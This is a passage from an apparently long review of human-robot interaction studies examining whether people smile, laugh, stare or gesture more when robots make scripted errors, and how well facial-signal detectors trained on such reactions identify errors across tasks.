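The bartender videos and the NAO experiment had no error-free baseline, but three later studies of physical tasks also recorded people while the robot worked correctly. People assembled things with a two-armed robot, told a "trainee robot" where to put laundry, or searched a hospital cart for supplies while a robot told them which drawer to open. These studies can compare reactions to errors with reactions to correct performance, but their published results include much less about smiles than about other reactions.

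### Six hundred errors during assembly work

In *Static and temporal differences in social signals between error-free and erroneous situations*, Cahya, Ramakrishnan and Giuliani (2019) filmed 50 people working with a robot that made deliberate errors. According to a co-author's web page for the paper, the robot was a two-armed industrial model, the ABB YuMi.

Loureiro describes a session in three parts. The robot first asked the person five interview questions, then gave step-by-step instructions for an assembly. In the last part, the person had to ask the robot for the parts missing from an assembly plan. The team took most of the robot's errors from the NAO experiment but divided technical failures into execution errors and planning errors. In an execution error, the robot starts the right action but fails at it, while in a planning error it successfully carries out the wrong action, as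 it would if it handed over the wrong part.

Rahul Ramachandran's dissertation, *Human's Social Signals during Error Situations in Human-Robot Interaction*, apparently used the same recordings. It covers 200 norm violations, 200 execution errors and 200 planning errors, an average of four of each per person. A workshop report, *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, mentions 1,200 videos showing 600 errors. If each video shows one situation, half of them are error-free, which would provide a large baseline for comparison.

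Cahya and colleagues used software based on OpenFace to mark social signals in both error and error-free situations. People showed more facial expressions, head gestures and gaze shifts during errors, and their expressions and gaze shifts lasted longer. They also spent more time looking at the robot and the table, and less time looking at the objects.

This is good evidence that faces move more when a robot errs. The software applied the same rules throughout and had no information about when errors occurred, whereas a human coder who sees a robot fumble may start looking for a reaction. But the result could have other causes. Talking moves the lips, so if people commented on the errors, the program may have counted some speech as expression. Loureiro reports that the team suspected that people froze during execution errors, and someone who freezes halfway through a smile holds the expression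 longer without smiling more often.

Facial expressions could have increased overall while smiling stayed the same or even fell. The paper's abstract treats facial expressions as a group, and Loureiro reports that the team linked its most relevant action units to fear and surprise. Psychologists usually describe those emotions by raised brows, widened eyes and a dropped or stretched mouth. Neither includes AU12, the lip movement of a smile. The workshop report does say that participants often smile during errors, but it summarises the older bartender videos in the same passage, and its wording closely follows the abstract of that earlier paper.

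Using equal numbers of errors and error-free situations also makes errors look easier to detect than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that people smile during 60% of errors and 40% of correct stretches. A smile then multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5. In a balanced collection, the chance that a smiling person has just seen an error is 60%. If the robot errs in only one stretch out of ten, a smile raises the chance of an error from 10% to about 14%. Smiles outside errors are probably also more common in public than in a laboratory. Stiber and colleagues traced the smiles in their hallway to companions, passers-by and phones as well as to the robot.

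The dissertation doesn't provide the missing smile rate, because all 600 situations that Ramachandran annotated by hand were errors. It does report that people showed more signals during planning errors than during execution errors or norm violations. In the NAO experiment, by contrast, an execution error (the failed grasp) drew the most signals, perhaps only because people had the robot attempt it several times.

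Ramachandran also found that people differed in which signals they showed. His programs were usually worst at recognising norm violations, but for some participants they recognised these better than execution errors. An average rise in facial expressions may therefore describe some of the 50 people poorly.

### Laughing at a trainee robot

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) told 42 people they would be working with a trainee robot learning to sort washing. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot, standing among four baskets. The robot came to be called Laundrobot after several participants suggested the name.

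Participants had twelve garments to sort. For each one, they read on a screen which basket it belonged in, put it on the table and told Laundrobot what to do, using whatever words and gestures came naturally. There were three versions of the task:

- **Error-free (16 people).** The actor made no deliberate errors.
- **Errors without help (13 people).** The actor made a deliberate error on garments 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, then waited for the participant to put things right.
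- **Errors with help (13 people).** The actor made errors on the same garments but recovered the item when told about the mistake.

The actor's most common error was dropping the garment in the wrong basket. Because the errors always fell on the same six garments, the error-free group provides an unusually good baseline. Barnard and colleagues could have compared laughter when the actor mishandled the fifth garment with laughter when the actor handled it correctly, at the same point in the session.

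They coded laughs and smiles by hand for each garment but published no such comparison. They counted 133 laughs and say that laughs came more often in response to errors. They don't report the number of laughs in each of the three versions or the total number of smiles.

"More often" could describe a large difference or a very small one. The study involved 504 garments, 156 of them with deliberate errors (six for each of the 26 people in the error groups). If errors made no difference, about 41 of the 133 laughs would have come with those 156 garments. Any number from 42 to 133 would count as "more often", or 0.27 to 0.85 laughs per deliberate error. At the lower end, people would have laughed almost as often at the garments that went into the right basket.

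The comparison is also harder because a garment in the wrong basket takes longer to deal with than a correctly sorted one, so people could have laughed more in total without laughing more per minute.

When the actor threw a garment at one participant, the participant laughed, said "I'm not a basket, this is a basket", and laughed again while confirming which things were baskets. The participant was clearly amused but was also correcting a mistake, so a program would have had to ignore the words to interpret the laughter as approval.

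Other laughs sounded less cheerful. Barnard and colleagues describe participants who seemed nervous, laughed in disbelief, apologised and wondered whether their own instructions had caused the error. Participants said "sorry" 31 times over garments with errors and 15 times over those without. They may have been laughing at themselves, like the toolbox builders who smiled when they had made an assembly mistake of their own.

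The researchers found no difference in some participants' faces and movements after an error and after a success. When the robot made an error, these participants simply repeated the instruction, louder or in more detail.

Reactions also tended to weaken over repeated errors. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards Laundrobot at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Another still laughed straight after the fourth and fifth errors. Barnard and colleagues suggest that the weakening may show acceptance or resignation, which would have very different implications for whether the robot should carry on.

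### Stares, pointing fingers and trips to the basket

The paper does give totals for twelve kinds of look, posture and gesture in each version of the task. Since the error-free group was larger, the totals need dividing by the number of people. Six of them come out like this:

| Average per person | Error-free | Errors without help | Errors with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stares | 20.6 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
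| Touches of own body, such as the face | 7.1 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Pointing with a still finger | 9.8 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Looks at objects | 51.1 | 89.5 | 62.5 |
| Moves towards Laundrobot | 7.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Leans in some direction | 19.4 | 19.5 | 17.5 |

Staring, self-touching and pointing rose in both error groups. Moves towards Laundrobot nearly doubled when participants had to fetch the garment themselves, but didn't rise when the actor playing the robot fetched it. A detector that relied on people moving towards the robot would mostly detect them fixing an error, and would have little evidence of errors that the robot fixed itself.

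Barnard and colleagues say that people leaned in a direction less often when Laundrobot made errors. The raw total was lower, but mostly because the error-free group had three more people.

The sessions with errors probably also ran longer, which would raise every count. But longer sessions can't fully explain the stares and self-touching, because leaning and moving towards Laundrobot did not increase in the group where the actor helped to fix the errors.

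### What an actor in the robot's place changes

Participants who expected a robot and met a person in mirrored sunglasses had something to laugh at before anything went wrong. The error-free group met the same kind of actor, so this alone would not invalidate a comparison between errors and correct work. But it makes the total amount of laughter a poor measure of how much people laugh at machines.

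The more serious problem is that an actor may change how funny the errors are. Bremers and colleagues discuss amusement at other people's embarrassment, which could apply directly when a human plays the part. A professional performer who throws a shirt at someone also has a sense of timing that an industrial arm lacks. Comparison with the error-free group can't correct for this, because the actors in that group performed no deliberate errors.

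Laundrobot's participants also had the actor for company. They averaged 0.26 laughs per garment across all garments, including those sorted correctly. That figure is closer to the 0.30 laughs per error situation for groups in the 201 videos than to the 0.05 for single users, although a garment and an error situation are different units, and a researcher was also in the room to answer questions.

It is also somewhat unclear what participants thought the mistake was. A person who sees a robot arm miss a basket will probably assume that it malfunctioned. A person who sees a healthy adult miss the same basket will know the shirt is in the wrong place, but may suspect that the adult missed deliberately because the experiment required it, and laugh at having spotted the trick.

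Barnard and colleagues consider using an actor acceptable because their participants showed signals similar to those in robot studies. The similarity supports using this method to identify which behaviours to look for, but not to estimate how often they would occur with a robot. The team plans to repeat the study with a robot arm.

### A cart that points to the wrong drawer

A crash cart is a hospital trolley that holds drugs and equipment for emergencies. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, fitted such carts with a voice and strips of lights. When someone asked for an item, the cart named a drawer and lit the strip beside it, and the person took the item out. The study used a Wizard of Oz design, in which an operator secretly controlled the cart while standing next to it and appearing only to supervise.

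The 41 participants were 12 healthcare workers in a hospital and 29 people without clinical expertise in a university laboratory, where the drawers held things like tape, pencils and batteries. Each was meant to make five requests in random order. One went smoothly, and the others each met a different failure:

- **Speech:** the cart said "Open the drawer" without saying which.
- **Timing:** it waited three seconds before answering.
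- **Search:** it named and lit up the wrong drawer.
- **Comprehension:** it said that it hadn't understood and asked the person to repeat the request.

After leaving out trials in which two failures ran together, the team compared 153 failures with 36 successful retrievals, a small baseline.

Participants chose the main emotion they felt in each trial. For failures, the most common answers were confusion (47), annoyance (40) and frustration (31). For successes, they were surprise (11), relief (9) and confidence (6). Participants also rated each trial from 1 (most pleasant) to 5 (least pleasant). Among the 34 who had usable trials of both kinds, the median was 1.0 for successes and 3.8 for failures, and almost nobody rated failures as more pleasant than successes.

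Only one of the 153 answers named amusement, after a speech failure. Amusement wasn't on the list of emotions, so that person had to write it in. The form also asked for only one dominant emotion, so someone who found the cart both confusing and funny would probably have ticked "confusion". People were therefore probably amused more often than this count indicates.

Even so, these failures were probably less entertaining than a robot shouting "yellow". The cart had no arm, so it could not drop things, and a three-second pause has little physical comedy. Batra and colleagues note that clinical roles call for emotional restraint, which may have affected the healthcare workers, although no lives were at stake during the study.

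The team also asked people how they would have liked the cart to recover from each trial. For the 153 failures, nobody answered that no recovery was needed. But across the whole dataset, people also picked a recovery strategy for successes 30 times and answered that no recovery was needed only twice. Many participants seem to have filled in the question because it was there, so it can't measure approval.

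The published results don't include a count of smiles. Batra and colleagues recorded faces throughout and used Google's MediaPipe software to estimate action units frame by frame, but they analysed only the questionnaires. The dataset includes these estimates, so another team could compare AU12 and AU6 in failures and successes. The comparison would be rough because there were only 36 successes. If people smiled in half of them, the 95% interval would run from about 34% to 66%, before allowing for any errors the software makes in recognising smiles.

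The questionnaires may also help interpret the fading reactions to Laundrobot. With the cart, participants reported confusion less often over successive trials and frustration more often, with frustration peaking at 28.2% of answers in the fourth trial. If the same happened with the laundry, a participant who had stopped laughing by the fourth error may have been getting more annoyed. A robot that interpreted the weaker facial reaction as acceptance would then continue while the person's annoyance was growing.

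### Which reactions rose with errors

No reaction is known to have increased in all three studies. Barnard and colleagues counted people's behaviours, while Batra and colleagues analysed people's accounts of how they had felt, so those two studies share no measure.

The gaze results come closest to agreeing across the studies. People shifted their gaze more during errors in the assembly work and stared more at a faulty Laundrobot. But during assembly, people spent less time looking at objects when the robot made an error, whereas participants who had to rescue their own laundry looked at objects far more often.

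In the laundry-sorting study, participants laughed more when the robot made errors than when it worked correctly, but the size of the increase is unknown and a human was present. Neither that study nor the cart study reports how often participants smiled during errors or correct work. In the assembly study, the increase in facial expressions may have come from parts of the face not involved in smiling.

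Barnard and colleagues saw expressions of surprise when Laundrobot made mistakes, and the action units that stood out in the assembly study were linked partly to surprise. With the cart, however, people reported surprise in 31% of successes and only 5% of failures, probably because the cart failed in four trials out of five and people came to expect it. If so, people whose successful trial came first should have been less surprised by it than those whose success came last, but the paper doesn't break down the answers by trial order.

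Smiles could easily follow the same pattern, since people smile from relief as well as amusement. A detector trained on a mostly reliable robot might learn that a startled smile means an error, then wrongly report one when an unreliable robot surprises people by finding the right drawer. *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction* provides some more direct evidence that errors increase smiling. People smiled and laughed especially in the group that robot errors had frustrated, with both of the robots in the study.

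## Cooking and negotiating with a robot: smiles that rose in one task and fell in the other

Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures*, compared smiling during robot errors with smiling during correct work, which the assembly, laundry and hospital-cart studies did not do. People smiled more during errors in one of the two tasks and less in the other.

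### Ten scripted errors

In the first task, 44 people each made spring rolls twice from unfamiliar recipes, asking a machine which ingredient to take next. In one session the machine was a Furhat, a robot head with a projected human-like face. In the other it was an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with no face. The cooks were alone in the room, and a hidden operator chose the machine's replies.

The other recordings came from the Niki and Julie corpus, a set of conversations designed to measure how much a robot influences people. In 103 sessions, a person and a NAO, again with a hidden operator, negotiated a ranking, such as which items mattered most for surviving in a desert or which works of art to save from a fire.

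Both scripts included five kinds of error:

| Cooking | Number | Negotiation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave wrong guidance | 102 | Asked the person to repeat what they had said | 468 |
| Answered late | 77 | Answered a question wrongly | 142 |
| Started the session again | 72 | Ignored the person when a reply was due | 133 |
| Repeated an earlier instruction | 68 | Said something irrelevant or unintelligible | 90 |
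| Timed its speech badly | 63 | Repeated itself while interrupting | 46 |

Most of these are social norm violations, though a robot that suddenly welcomes the cook again may look like it is malfunctioning. Cooks encountered about four errors per session, and negotiators more than eight. The error labels come from the script, whereas the later study by Janssens and colleagues used users' own judgements.

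Kontogiorgos and colleagues compared what people did while speaking after an error with what they did while speaking at other times. The cooking task had 382 stretches of speech with an error and 442 without, and the negotiation task had 879 with an error and 1,061 without.

### The same two muscles, in opposite directions

OpenFace rated the intensity of each facial movement on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings over each stretch of speech. They also used a dictionary program to find words that express positive or negative emotion:

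| Average | Cooking, no error | Cooking, error | Negotiation, no error | Negotiation, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU12 (lip corners) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| AU6 (cheeks) | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Positive words, % | 12.11 | 6.46 | 9.48 | 3.30 |
| Negative words, % | 1.21 | 1.85 | 3.86 | 2.28 |

Both facial movements that make up a typical smile became stronger during errors in the cooking task and weaker during errors in the negotiation task. These measurements are of intensity, so they can't be converted into the counts and shares used in other studies. An average intensity of 0.71 could come from a faint smile that lasts the whole time or a broad one that lasts a moment.

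These changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The statistical model included a separate baseline for each participant, so one person who smiles at everything could not produce the difference, as they could have in the tests on the 201 videos. All four changes also remain statistically significant after correction for testing 17 action units. However, the model used the same effect of an error on smiling for everyone, which probably makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

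People's words became less positive in both tasks. Kontogiorgos and colleagues describe this as a shift towards negative emotion, but "less emotional" would be more accurate, because negative words became rarer in negotiation and their rise during cooking could be chance. Some of the change may be trivial, since cooks said only 4.4 words at a time on average when nothing had gone wrong. A single "great" after a useful instruction could make up almost a quarter of what they said.

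When the robot made errors in the cooking task, people smiled more but used about half as many positive words per hundred, so their words would still have been a useful check on the smiles.

### What might explain the reversal

Kontogiorgos and colleagues offer two possible explanations, the nature of the task and whether people realised that the errors were intentional.

When cooking goes well, people can follow an instruction without saying much and have little to smile about, so a robot's error may have given them a reason to smile. A negotiation that goes well is a conversation, and people usually smile during conversations. Negotiators tended to "freeze" when the robot stopped responding, which may have interrupted that smiling.

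While the robot was working properly, negotiators smiled no more than cooks, with an average AU12 of 0.47 for negotiators and 0.50 for cooks. They should have smiled more if the explanation above were complete. Different camera positions make this comparison less reliable, but most of the gap between the tasks seems to come from what happened during errors.

The errors in one task may have been funnier than those in the other. In more than half of the negotiation errors, the robot asked people to repeat themselves. At the robot bar, customers had liked the bartender less the more often it asked for their order. In the cooking task, the robot told people to pick up ingredients that weren't there, or greeted them several minutes into the conversation. The paper doesn't report smiles for each kind of error. Comparing smiles after only the wrong answers and repetitions, which occurred in both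 tasks, would show whether the mix of errors mattered.

The idea that people knew the errors were intentional has less support. Someone who suspects a trick may well smile at it, as Laundrobot's participants may have done. But this would explain the reversal only if the cooks were more suspicious than the negotiators, who encountered about twice as many errors. Nobody knows whether they were, because the recordings don't show what participants suspected.

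Negotiators might also have grown tired of smiling at so many errors. Kontogiorgos and colleagues checked whether reactions changed over the session and found no trend in the negotiation task. They reported only correlations above 0.15, so a slight decline is possible.

### Faces, smart speakers and looking at the robot

The cooking results combine sessions with the Furhat and sessions with the Echo, so they don't show whether people smiled more at the Furhat, which has a face. A 2020 study by Kontogiorgos, van Waveren and others had compared reactions to the two machines in the same cooking task.

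Co-author van Waveren reports in *Paper Accepted to HRI20. Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures* that errors by the human-like robot had a stronger effect on where people looked, while people responded to the smart speaker's errors more through speech. A detector designed for one machine might therefore rely on the wrong signals with the other.

The 2020 study also asked people to judge the cooks' emotional states from the recordings. According to Loureiro, two annotators worked in the laboratory, one with sound and one without, and another 192 took part online. The annotator who couldn't hear the recordings did worst. Facial expressions were evidently hard to interpret without knowing what people were saying or what the robot had just said. Loureiro calls smiling especially ambiguous and takes the annotators' 85% agreement as a sign that even humans don't fully agree about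 reactions to errors.

The team's automatic detector used gaze, head movement and speech, with head movement the most useful. It did not use facial muscle data, so its results don't show whether smiles were informative.

### Measuring a smile while someone is talking

The facial measurements in the 2021 study cover only the time when the speech recogniser marked the person as speaking. If someone smiled silently at a robot that was ignoring them and stopped before speaking again, the smile didn't count.

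Speech also moves the mouth. In both tasks, people raised their upper lips more during errors. They also parted their lips more in cooking and dropped their jaws more in negotiation. People spoke louder during errors too. Kontogiorgos and colleagues think people were pronouncing their words with exaggerated care, as speakers often do when they think a machine has misheard them.

The apparent smiles might be a by-product of how much people spoke. After errors, cooks said more (7.3 words at a time against 4.4) and smiled more, while negotiators said less (7.5 words against 14.0) and smiled less. Longer stretches of speech might leave more time for a smile to develop.

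Careful pronunciation alone probably doesn't explain the changes in smiling, because it seems to have increased in both tasks while smiles rose in one and fell in the other. The change in AU6 (cheek raising) also counts against this explanation, since forming words involves the cheeks less than the lips. But the estimates of cheek and lip movement may not be fully independent, and the paper doesn't compare smiles in stretches of speech of similar length.

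The two tasks also differed in speaking pace. Negotiators spoke about 2.5 words per second when there was no error and 3 when there was, which is a normal conversational pace. Cooks averaged about 0.8 in both conditions, so unless the recogniser missed most of their words, their recordings must include long pauses. The cooking measurements may therefore include many smiles from people who were waiting or thinking, whereas the negotiation measurements come almost entirely from people in mid-sentence. This could account for some of the reversal even if people found the errors equally funny in both tasks.

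The other facial movements are also hard to interpret. Kontogiorgos and colleagues link some of them to surprise, but surprise should raise the outer brows, and the cooks' outer brows rose less during errors. Negotiators lowered their brows more, which could mean annoyance or just effort. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software often labelled people's faces "Sad" or "Disgust" when they were concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer.

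### A detector that worked until the task changed

Kontogiorgos and colleagues built an error detector that worked in five steps:

1. A speech recogniser found when the person was speaking and transcribed the words.
2. Other programs measured facial movements, gaze and head position, as well as properties of the voice such as loudness and pitch. A language model converted the words into numbers that represent their meaning.
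3. The system averaged the face and voice measurements over each stretch of speech and recorded how much they varied.
4. A method called gradient boosting combined many small decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether AU12 is above a certain level, and each new tree tries to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.
5. The researchers tested the detector on people whose data it had not seen during training.

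The averages don't preserve the order of events, so a frown followed by a smile looks the same as a smile followed by a frown. The team tried a neural network that kept the order, but it performed worse, perhaps because each task had fewer than 2,000 examples.

The scores below give equal weight to recognising errors and recognising error-free speech, so guessing scores 50%. In the last two columns, the detector learned from one task and was tested on the other:

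| Signals used | Within cooking | Within negotiation | Cooking to negotiation | Negotiation to cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, gaze and head | 64.3% | 62.8% | 49.9% | 40.7% |
| Voice | 68.4% | 70.8% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| Words | 69.3% | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| All of these | 75.1% | 77.4% | 55.7% | 49.6% |

Within a task, the detector did clearly better than guessing, even on people it had not been trained on. The visual signals were the least useful on their own. They included gaze and head position as well as smiles, so smiles alone would probably have done worse than 64% and 63%.

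The team also trained the detector to identify which of the five errors had occurred, if any. It was right 59.1% of the time in cooking and 34.4% in negotiation, compared with 16.7% for guessing in either task. Repetitions were particularly hard to recognise, because people reacted to them much as they did when nothing was wrong. In the LEGO experiment, every participant noticed when the NAO repeated a question six times, but a single repetition is easier to ignore.

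Almost all of the detector's advantage disappeared when the task changed. This gives little support to Bremers and colleagues' hope that social cues can help robots detect errors across different conditions. A measurement's importance to the detector in one task was almost uncorrelated with its importance in the other (r = 0.03).

The lowest score, 40.7%, was below the roughly 50% expected from a detector that had learned nothing useful about cooking, so this detector was systematically wrong. Reversing all its answers would have raised the score to 59.3%. This pattern would be expected if the detector had learned from the negotiators that stronger smiles mean things are going well, and was then tested on cooks, who smiled more at errors.

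Smiles may not be the only cause, since two of the three head angles also changed in opposite directions. The detector trained on cooking did not fall below chance in negotiation, but differences in camera position may have hidden the effect there. A decision tree that learns a cut-off for head angle in one room can give almost everyone in another room the same answer, which produces a score near 50% whatever their expressions.

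Kontogiorgos and colleagues suggest that the detector failed to transfer partly because people use different words when cooking and ranking items. They recommend that robots focus mainly on nonverbal signals, some of which changed in the same way in both tasks. But when they trained the detector on one task and tested it on the other, words alone scored slightly above 50% in both directions, while visual signals scored worst. A program can have trouble recognising a reaction when the camera moves, even if people react the same way in both tasks.

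### Two rules about smiles

Suppose a robot follows the rule that a stronger smile means an error. The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. If AU12 is normally distributed around each person's own average, with the same spread whether or not there is an error, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the test statistic for the difference in AU12, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of stretches of speech with and without an error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values of $t$ are 5.79 for cooking and −3.62 for negotiation. Real smile intensities are more lopsided than this assumes, so the results are only approximate:

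| Rule | AUC in cooking | AUC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger smile means an error | about 0.61 | about 0.45 |
| A stronger smile means approval | about 0.39 | about 0.55 |

In the cooking task, a smile raises the odds that the robot has made an error, but in negotiation it lowers them. A rule that treats smiles as a sign of error therefore does worse than guessing in negotiation, and the opposite rule does worse than guessing in cooking. Changing how strong a smile has to be before the robot responds wouldn't help, because the robot would still misread what a smile means in that task.

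A robot programmed to use the better rule for each task would still reach only about 0.61 and 0.55. Even the 0.55 overstates how well smiles indicate approval, because the approval rule is scored as right whenever someone smiles while the robot is following its script correctly. A negotiator may smile politely while rejecting what the robot has just said about saving a painting.

Combining the smile with another signal might work better. Loureiro cites work by Barkhuysen and colleagues in which people smiled when a spoken-dialogue system had a problem, often while frowning or raising their eyebrows. Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, interprets one user's smile and gaze towards the robot as signs that she hadn't understood it. But people also smile and look at each other in ordinary conversation, so relying on smiles and gaze could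 easily cause false alarms in a negotiation.

The 2021 detector's decision trees had access to smiles, brow movements and gaze together, so it could already use such combinations, but it still failed to transfer. *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025) instead relies on gaze and, like the early head-and-shoulders detector, does not use smiles.

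## Teaching a robot that then gets it wrong: a detector that also reacted to success

Researchers never asked the cooks or the negotiators whether a particular reply from the machine was right, so they could compare the participants' smiles only with a script. A person teaching a robot, however, has to tell it how it did. The teacher also watches for success as closely as for failure, and may smile at either.

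### Eleven people and a dance

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, to a small humanoid robot called DARwIn-OP. For each arm and leg, the teacher stretched the limb towards the robot, drew it back, stretched it out again and shook it. Then the teacher raised both arms and shook them, which was the robot's cue to perform everything it had learned so far. The robot then asked whether it had done the dance correctly, and the teacher answered "affirmative" or "negative".

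This answer measures approval directly, which few studies of robot errors do. Hayes and colleagues programmed the robot to make one obvious mistake, either adding three movements for a limb or leaving out most of that limb's movements. The robot also made unplanned mistakes when its sensor misread what the teacher had done. The teachers believed the study was about how well people can teach a robot.

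Two coders counted 15 kinds of behaviour in the videos, including smiles but not laughter. They sorted the counts by what the robot was doing at the time: performing the moves for a limb correctly, performing them with a mistake that the teacher went on to report, or waiting for its answer. These are the averages per stretch of video for the seven behaviours that were most common during mistakes:

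| Average per stretch | Correct | With a mistake | Waiting for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Glance away from the robot | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Head tilt | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Teachers smiled about twice as often when the robot got a limb wrong, but nearly every other behaviour was also about twice as common. The 15 behaviours together averaged 1.09 per correct stretch and 2.23 per stretch with a mistake, and smiles made up between 6% and 7% of both totals.

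Hayes and colleagues write that smiles and nods seemed common when the robot performed correctly, although their averages for both are higher during mistakes. They may have been thinking of particular people who smiled and nodded along with the robot and then said "affirmative".

The coding method could also have counted approving smiles as responses to mistakes. The team couldn't pinpoint when a teacher noticed a mistake, so the coders counted everything the teacher did while the robot was moving the limb it got wrong as a response to the mistake. One teacher nodded at each correct movement of a limb that the robot had previously got wrong, and stopped nodding when the robot made another mistake. If that mistake was in the same limb, the coders counted the approving nods before it as responses to the mistake too.

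Boredom may have lowered the figures for correct performance. The robot repeated all the limbs it knew each time, so teachers watched the same correct arm movements again and again. One looked away while the robot performed an entire limb correctly, and another walked away to fetch the instruction sheet. The table is therefore weak evidence that mistakes made people smile, and even weaker evidence that success did.

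The sample of only 11 people adds to the doubt. The coders recorded an average of 31.9 behaviours per person, but the most expressive teacher showed 77.5, or 22% of the total. Three others showed hardly any, even during mistakes they later reported. Smiles were rare enough that one or two cheerful people could have produced the whole difference. Hayes and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered them dubious with so few people.

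Some teachers seemed amused by a first mistake and showed more negative reactions when the robot made another. If that pattern is common, a robot that treated smiles as approval would be most likely to misread them at the first mistake. Hayes and colleagues suggest looking at combinations of cues, since a smile with a tilted head and scrunched eyebrows might signal confusion.

A teacher's answer doesn't always match their facial expressions. One person frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot that it had done the dance correctly. In early trials of the task, Hayes and colleagues had noticed people ignoring mistakes, sometimes deliberately so that they could move on. The frowning teacher may have done the same, in which case their expressions reflected their opinion of the dance better than their answer did.

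### The robot arm that dropped the pasta

Hayes and colleagues hoped that robots would one day use such reactions to detect their own mistakes. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) built a detector meant to do this from people's faces alone.

The researchers asked 23 people to teach a robot arm to unpack two boxes of pasta from a crate. Each person guided the arm by hand through the movements for one box. The arm then placed that box correctly and dropped the other one. The teaching had no effect, because the researchers had programmed every movement in advance, including the drop. An experimenter ran the session from another room, since Giuliani and colleagues had found that people showed more social signals when an experimenter was in view.

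All 23 people said afterwards that they had seen an error. They rated its severity at 4.91 out of 7 and mostly didn't blame themselves. On average, their faces began to change half a second after the coders were certain that the error was happening, and took nearly 12 seconds to return to normal.

Two people showed no visible reaction to the drop. Two others reacted strongly whenever the robot picked something up, although everyone had first watched it move wooden blocks so that the novelty would wear off. Stiber and colleagues left these four people out when they trained the detector.

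### From muscle readings to an alarm

OpenFace estimated the intensity of 17 action units three times a second, using whichever of two cameras had the clearer view of the face. Stiber and colleagues fed these intensities into a very small neural network with about 80 adjustable numbers. It had four units in its middle layer and two outputs, "error" and "no error".

The network classified each third of a second separately, with no information about what had come before. A twitch could therefore produce a stray "error". To filter these out, the detector added up the last 11 classifications, a window of 3.67 seconds, and raised an alarm when the total reached 6:

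$$\sum_{i=0}^{10} e_{t-i}\,c_{t-i}\;\ge\;6$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the network classified that moment as an error and 0 if it didn't, and $c$ is the network's confidence in its answer, from 0.5 to 1.

Each moment adds at most 1 to the total, so the detector needs at least six "error" moments, or two seconds of footage, to raise an alarm. At a confidence of 0.75 it needs eight. If the average confidence is below about 0.55, even 11 in a row aren't enough. A one-second smile therefore can't trigger an alarm, whatever the reason for it, but a laugh or a satisfied smile that lasts several seconds can.

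Stiber and colleagues tested the detector on each of the 19 remaining people after training it on the other 18. It detected every drop, with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds. It also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial, counting any alarm that didn't overlap with the person's reaction to the error. Since each trial contained one drop, about 38% of alarms were false.

These results make the detector look somewhat better than it was, because they leave out the four people who were hardest to classify. When Stiber and colleagues ran the detector on these four separately, it missed the drop for both people who hadn't reacted and raised two false alarms for each of the two who reacted to everything. Across all 23 people, it missed at least two drops and raised at least 0.68 false alarms per trial.

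The trials were also short, at about 65 seconds each, so the detector raised a false alarm roughly every 1.8 minutes. *Flexible Robot Error Detection Using Natural Human Responses for Effective HRI* (Stiber, 2024) cites an estimate that deployed robots make a significant error every few hours. If a robot made one error every three hours and false alarms continued at the same rate, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real error. The true ratio would probably be much lower, because people who use a robot every day don't watch it as closely or react to it as often. But false alarms could still be a nuisance in a kitchen, where errors would be much rarer than in the experiment, which had one in every trial.

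### Five new people and mostly new errors

The researchers next tested the detector, without retraining it, on five new people who taught the arm to sort plastic pipes and joints into bins. Each person saw three of six possible errors. The robot could drop an object, hit the bin with it, put it in the wrong bin, miss the bin, or fail to pick it up in one of two ways.

The detector raised 0.40 false alarms per trial and missed 0.27 errors per trial, or four of the 15. The typical delay rose to 5.98 seconds, although people were no slower to react. On average, their faces changed almost exactly when the coders became sure of the error. Some people reacted earlier because they could see the arm heading for the wrong place.

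The detector was slowest to detect failed pick-ups, at 8.48 seconds, but it missed more drops and collisions (two of five each) than errors of the other types (one of five each). The missed drops are a little surprising, since a drop was the only error in its training data. With only five errors of each type, though, one more or one fewer miss would change the order.

Training the detector on one of a person's trials before testing it on the rest cut the delay by 0.74 seconds. Stiber and colleagues compare this to people finding friends' faces easier to read than strangers'. They don't report whether the extra training reduced the false alarms.

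### Alarms at correct placements

Stiber and colleagues found that every false alarm in both studies was set off by a reaction to some other robot action. Some people reacted when the robot put an object in the right place, and others showed relief when it worked properly again after an error. The researchers conclude that the detector cannot distinguish reactions to good actions from reactions to bad ones, and that "it needs context".

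They illustrate this with two pictures of similar facial reactions. In one, the arm is moving away from a bin after correctly placing a pipe in it. In the other, the arm is pushing the same bin with the same pipe.

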